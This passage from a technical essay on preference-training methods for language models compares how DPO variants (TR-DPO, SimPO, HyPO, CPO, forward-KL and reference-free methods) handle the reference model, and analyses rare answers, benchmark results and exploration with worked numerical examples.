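| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rises every time β falls, as expected if the reference margin had been keeping the model from ranking some pairs correctly. Answer quality peaks at a β of 0.01 or 0.02 and drops quickly below that. Liu and colleagues found that a small β leads to extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, which they think makes the model unstable. Because answer quality peaks well below β = 0.1, a new method that beats DPO at that setting may have beaten only a badly tuned baseline.

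### A broader reference

If the larger model is aligned before it is distilled, it generates the answers, provides the starting point for training and serves as the reference, so this order addresses both traps. Cha and Cho's align-first models earned more reward than their distil-first models, but the two setups also differed in several other ways. Aligning first requires preference training at the larger model's size, and another round of distillation whenever the preference data change.

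Keeping the small policy and using the larger model only as the reference takes less compute. Suppose the larger model gives B once in a thousand answers and the distilled policy gives it once in a million. At β = 0.1, changing the reference raises the probability of B in the tilted optimum from 0.022 to 0.96. B's log-ratio starts at −6.9 nats, so the penalty on B is negative and acts as a bonus of 0.69. But the policy still rarely produces B at first, so learning is slow. With the simple one-score-per-answer policy, B's probability takes about 315,000 exact gradient steps to reach one half, compared with 500,000 without any penalty.

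In DPO, using the larger model as the anchor halves B's deficit. At β = 0.7, this raises the gradient weight at a tie from 0.00006 to 0.008, which is still small but more than 100 times as large. The extra computation is modest, because a developer can calculate the larger model's log-probabilities once, before training.

The initial gap between policy and reference is harmless here because the policy gives B a lower probability than the reference does. A gap does damage when a developer has taught the policy to give B but keeps an older model as the reference. The obvious remedy is to use the newly taught model as the reference too. If policy and reference both start with B at one half, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives B a probability above 99.99%.

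Some evidence suggests that a different reference model can help DPO. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that they improved results only when compatible with the policy, probably because of similar architectures or pretraining data. The reference and the policy did not need to divide text into the same tokens. Yuan and colleagues used a reference from the same family as the policy, already trained with SimPO. In their method, this reference raised Llama 3's average across four AlpacaEval win rates by 4.1 points.

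Both papers tested stronger references, though, which don't necessarily produce a wider range of answers. Preference training can improve a model's typical answer while causing the model to stop producing some rare ones.

### A reference that moves

The reference can also follow the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did this in two ways, and called the resulting version of DPO TR-DPO, for "trust region". Their soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way toward the policy's after every step:

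> new reference = a · policy + (1 − a) · old reference

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. Their hard update keeps the reference unchanged for a fixed number of steps and then replaces it with a copy of the policy.

A hard update restarts every log-ratio at zero, because policy and reference are again identical. To see what this does over time, suppose training reaches the tilted optimum before each reset. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, so after k rounds

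> policy(y) is proportional to original reference(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with β divided by k. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, B's probability reaches 0.022 after the first round and 0.998 after the second, the same value as one run at β = 0.05. The KL divergence is then 3.8 nats from the latest reference but 13.8 nats from the original. The penalty applies only to the divergence from the latest reference, so nothing limits the total drift.

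Resets have an advantage over a smaller β in DPO, because β also scales the size of each step. At β = 0.7, the simple policy needs about 16,000 steps to bring B to a tie. If the reference resets every 10 steps, the weight keeps returning to one half and B reaches a tie in about 40 steps.

However, resets also amplify weak preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, each full round at β = 0.1 adds 0.4 nats to its margin. After 100 rounds, the margin has grown by 40 nats and the other answer has practically disappeared, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

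Gorbatovski and colleagues reported that TR-DPO outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B. The version they fine-tuned from the base model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones, against 18.2% for DPO. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 43.5% and 42.8%, against 40.3%. They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of training the baseline themselves, but Yuan and colleagues also found TR-DPO ahead of DPO in all four of their settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

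It is hard to know in advance how fast the reference should move. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise forum posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from DPO. Copying the policy into the reference every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons and lost 42%. Copying it every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%, and a soft update with a = 0.8 won 19% and lost 75%. Yet the Llama results above came from a = 0.8 and a copy every 32 steps.

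A reference that updates very quickly stays close to the current policy, so it provides almost no comparison with the past. If the policy's margin rises steadily and the parameters behave roughly linearly, a soft update with a = 0.6 keeps the reference less than one step behind. Every pair's weight then stays near one half, even for pairs the policy learned long ago. This may be why the faster settings did so badly on summaries.

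Gorbatovski and colleagues are concerned with overoptimisation, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and raises that of texts outside the data. They don't attribute their gains to pairs that the reference misranks. They suggest that as the weights approach zero, the loss surface flattens and training can no longer reverse the fall in the answers' probabilities, and that resets restore the surface's curvature. At the same KL divergence from the original model, their models scored better than those trained with ordinary DPO, particularly at larger divergences. This suggests that resets do more than a small β would, but it doesn't show that they overcome learning traps.

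### No reference at all

Deleting the reference margin removes the learning trap from DPO completely:

> loss = −log σ( β · policy margin )

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, goes further. It divides each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens and asks for a minimum difference between the two averages:

> loss = −log σ( β · ( log π(w)/length(w) − log π(l)/length(l) ) − target )

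A pair is pessimistic largely because its preferred answer is longer, so dividing by length matters. Dividing by length also puts SimPO's β on a different scale, with typical values of 2 to 10.

One drawback of removing the reference is that fluent text then has no advantage except through its reward. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference corresponds to maximising reward plus a bonus for variety. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), as if the reference had given every text the same probability.

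That matters because there are far more nonsensical texts than fluent ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about e^1,151 possible texts of 100 tokens. If fluent writing leaves around 3 nats of choice per token, only about e^300 of these are fluent. At β = 0.1, fluent texts would need a reward about 85 points higher than the rest to get half of the total probability. No preference data set contains comparisons that would teach such a gap. Training begins with a fluent model and stops long before it gets near this optimum, so stability depends on short training, small steps and whatever else the developer adds.

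Liu and colleagues point out that successful methods without a reference model add something in its place. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, and ORPO continues supervised training on the preferred answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference without adding a replacement, the result did not beat DPO at its best β. DPO at that β also outperformed ORPO, reversing the ranking reported in the ORPO paper.

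SimPO does better. Yuan and colleagues found it 3.3 to 6.4 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after choosing β for each method from a small set of values. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SimPO led by less than one point after correction for length (25.9% to 25.1%), and DPO led before the correction.

### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees

A compromise is to keep the reference margin where it is positive and delete it where it is negative. Yuan and colleagues call this Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO:

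> loss = −log σ( β · ( policy margin − max(0, reference margin) ) )

When B beats A, the reference margin of −13.8 becomes zero, and the pair keeps at least half its weight until the policy reaches a tie. When the reference already favours the winner, the loss is the same as DPO's. The change takes one line of code and made no real difference to training time.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from Yuan and colleagues' main comparison. They fine-tuned the "base" models themselves before preference training, while the "instruct" models had already been tuned by their developers.

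| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| TR-DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| HyPO | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. They don't explain the calculation, but the figure matches a plain average of twelve relative gains, one for each of three scores on each of the four models. The scores are the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Relative gains look larger when the baseline score is low. For example, Mistral's rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard counts as 76%. The average gain across all twelve scores is about 9 percentage points.

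In these runs, HyPO also differed from DPO in two ways besides the clipped margin. It used the SimPO-trained reference, and it subtracted a further 10 nats from every pair's gain so that training would push harder. For Llama 3, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over the length-controlled and raw win rates. With the clip alone, the lead was 4.7 points, so the clip accounts for roughly half of it. When both methods used the same starting model, reference and settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons.

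Clipping has a side effect when raters disagree, because it applies only to comparisons that B wins. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. DPO leaves the policy margin at the reference margin of −13.8, which is reasonable because the data show no preference. HyPO uses a reference margin of zero when B wins and 13.8 when A wins, so the policy margin settles halfway between 0 and −13.8, at −6.9, whatever the value of β. B's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand without any evidence that people prefer it. This helps restore a good answer that distillation removed, but it raises the probability of a bad answer just as much.

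Pairs with very different lengths are also a concern. In the VPN example, the reference model favoured "You're welcome." over the preferred paragraph by 458 nats. DPO at β = 0.1 gives such a pair little weight after a gain of 30 nats. HyPO keeps the pair's weight above one half until that exact paragraph is more likely than the two-word reply, which is an odd goal for a chat model. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors in the data when the reference correctly favours the response labelled as worse.

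Yang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the policy would rank every pair correctly. They add a third term to the usual objective, so that it becomes average reward, minus the penalty, plus γ times the average policy margin over the preference pairs. From this they derive the loss of their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, or CPO:

> loss = −log σ( β · (policy margin − reference margin) − γ · ( 1/ref(w) + 1/ref(l) ) )

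The objective has no best policy, because the added term grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, while the reward and the penalty stay finite. Also, 1/ref is enormous for any whole answer. With B as the winner and the paper's value of γ = 0.25, the extra term is about 250,000. At β = 0.1, B would need a gain of 2.5 million nats before its weight fell to one half. The paper's code presumably uses something milder, such as average token probabilities.

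On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did slightly better than SimPO and DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, against 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO, with error margins of about two points.

Yang and colleagues also tested a plain clipped reference margin. It scored 23.9%, below the 34.0% that CPO got in what appears to be the same later round of judging. They give no score from that round for DPO from the same starting model, so the test doesn't show whether clipping improves on DPO. They also propose, but did not test, a second method that sets a minimum margin for each pair. Its loss is algebraically identical to that of the smoothed version of HyPO.

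### Reversing the direction of the penalty

With forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, the objective becomes

> J(π) = average of r(y) − β · sum over y of ref(y) · log( ref(y)/π(y) )

The first average is still over the policy's answers. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve J, so the slope of J with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every answer. Call that common value λ:

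> r(y) + β · ref(y)/π(y) = λ
>
> π(y) = β · ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

The constant λ must be larger than the highest reward, and its exact value is the one that makes the probabilities sum to one. Deng and colleagues derive a similar condition with an added bonus for variety.

In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, a λ just above 1 gives answer A a probability of 0.1 × 0.999999 / 1, or about 0.10. B must get the remaining 0.90, which requires λ to exceed 1 by about 0.0000001. If B were a thousand times rarer under the reference, λ would be even closer to 1, and B would still get 0.90.

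| β | Reverse KL, B from one in a million | Forward KL, from one in a million | Forward KL, from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000016 | 0.000002 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under forward KL, when β is smaller than the reward difference, B's final probability is roughly 1 minus the ratio of β to that difference, and it hardly depends on B's reference probability. Forward KL weights each answer by how often the reference gives it, so B's own term is negligible. The penalty comes from A, whose fall from nearly 1 to 0.10 adds 2.3 nats to the divergence. At β = 0.05, forward KL leaves A with more probability than reverse KL does, because it more strongly penalises moving probability away from answers the reference often gives.

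This is close to ideal for a rare answer with a reliable reward, but it also removes most of the protection against errors in a reward model. Suppose the reference gives a third text, X, once in a trillion answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1.01. λ must then exceed 1.01, so B's probability falls to about 0.00001 and X takes the 0.90. Under reverse KL at the same β, X's probability would be only about two in a hundred million.

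Forward KL also doesn't help a rare answer that earns the same reward as a common one. The formula divides both reference probabilities by the same λ − r, so a million-to-one ratio between two correct methods doesn't change.

Forward KL doesn't help the policy find B any sooner either. With the simple policy at β = 0.1, B's probability still takes about 530,000 exact gradient steps to reach one half, and it is negligible for nearly all of that time.

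Deng and colleagues built their method, RAPO, on forward KL. It adds the bonus for variety and also flattens the reference distribution, raising each token's reference probability to a power between 0 and 1 and renormalising. The power is lower when an answer earned a low reward, which encourages the policy to try something else. A simpler version, RAPO-light, leaves the reference as it is. These are their pass@1024 scores on the AIME problems:

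| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO-light | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

Deng and colleagues compute their headline gains from the better of the two versions in each column. Neither version is best in every column, and each scores below GRPO in one. Each test has about 30 problems, so the larger model's gain from 74.4% to 80.9% is about two more problems solved.

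The direction of the penalty is also unlikely to explain any gain, because the penalty was so weak in these runs. The bonus for variety is a more plausible cause, as is the way their algorithm resets the reference to the current policy after each round of training.

Lee and colleagues argue against both dropping the penalty and turning it around. In their view, forward KL spreads probability over answers that have nothing to do with the reward. Their method, SAGE, keeps reverse KL and multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a guide function q. The best policy is then

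> policy(y) is proportional to q(y) · ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Since q multiplies the result just as exp(r/β) does, reweighting the reference by q is the same as adding β · log q(y) to the reward. At β = 0.1, a q about 45 times as large for B as for A would make the two answers equally likely.

The hard part is choosing q without knowing which rare answers are good. Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable q exists, but acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how to find it. They tried random noise, a version that favours tokens to which the policy gives low probability, and one based on entropy, which is high where several continuations are plausible. They prefer entropy because low-probability tokens are often just unusual wording. They report that SAGE improved both pass@1 and pass@256 on mathematics problems, and that the entropy version did best on average with GRPO.

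Of these methods, SAGE comes closest to helping with sampling, because a general preference for uncertain steps may lead the policy to generate more varied solutions. It still can't reward an answer until the policy has produced it.

### Getting the missing answers into training

The most dependable way to overcome the sampling trap is to add examples from outside. If distillation removed B, the larger model is an obvious source. If it gives B once in a thousand answers, 3,000 draws have a 95% chance of including B at least once. Reaching the same chance with the distilled model takes three million draws. A developer can then fine-tune the policy on these answers, or pair them with ordinary ones for DPO. The drawback is that somebody has to recognise B as good, by reading the samples or trusting a reward model.

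Without an outside source, a developer can raise the sampling temperature. Going from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between A and B, so B turns up about once in a thousand draws. But a higher temperature also makes every other unlikely token more likely, and a long answer soon turns into nonsense. And if the trainer corrects for the altered sampling in the standard way, it multiplies B's update by the ratio of B's real probability to its sampling probability, here about one in a thousand. On average, that exactly cancels the benefit of sampling B more often, although the updates become less erratic. To learn faster, the trainer has to use the samples differently, for instance as DPO pairs.

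Theorists describe the problem in terms of coverage, which here means how much more often a good policy gives an answer than the training data contain it. If the data come from the reference and a good policy would give B half the time, that ratio is 500,000. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every answer a policy might give. Methods that sample from the policy and apply an explicit penalty can manage with less, because the penalty itself keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Their own method combines DPO on fixed pairs with a KL penalty on fresh samples. (They also call it HyPO, but it has nothing to do with the clipped reference margin.)

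An exploration bonus tries to do without good coverage at the start. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie, Foster and colleagues begin with a version of DPO that collects new pairs as it trains, each with one answer from the current policy and one from the reference. They add a term that rewards the policy for giving the reference model's answers less probability:

> loss = DPO loss + c · sum of log π(y) over answers y drawn from the reference

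Almost every answer from the reference is A, so lowering this loss moves probability away from A and toward answers the policy has not produced. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons their method needs doesn't depend on how well the initial model covers good answers. They also give a two-answer example, much like A and B, in which the number of rounds needed by the same training without the bonus can grow exponentially with 1/β.

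The proof assumes that each round finds the policy with the lowest loss, which gradient training may not do. For the simple policy, lowering A's score by a small amount h reduces log π(A) by only h · π(B), because the probability can only move to B. The bonus's gradient therefore contains the same tiny factor, π(B), as the reward's did. In a language model, the probability can move to a huge number of other outputs, but most of them are nonsense.

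Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. They study a simplified language model that an algorithm can use only by sampling from it. Poor coverage need not increase the number of judgments the algorithm must collect, but it does set a minimum running time for any such algorithm.
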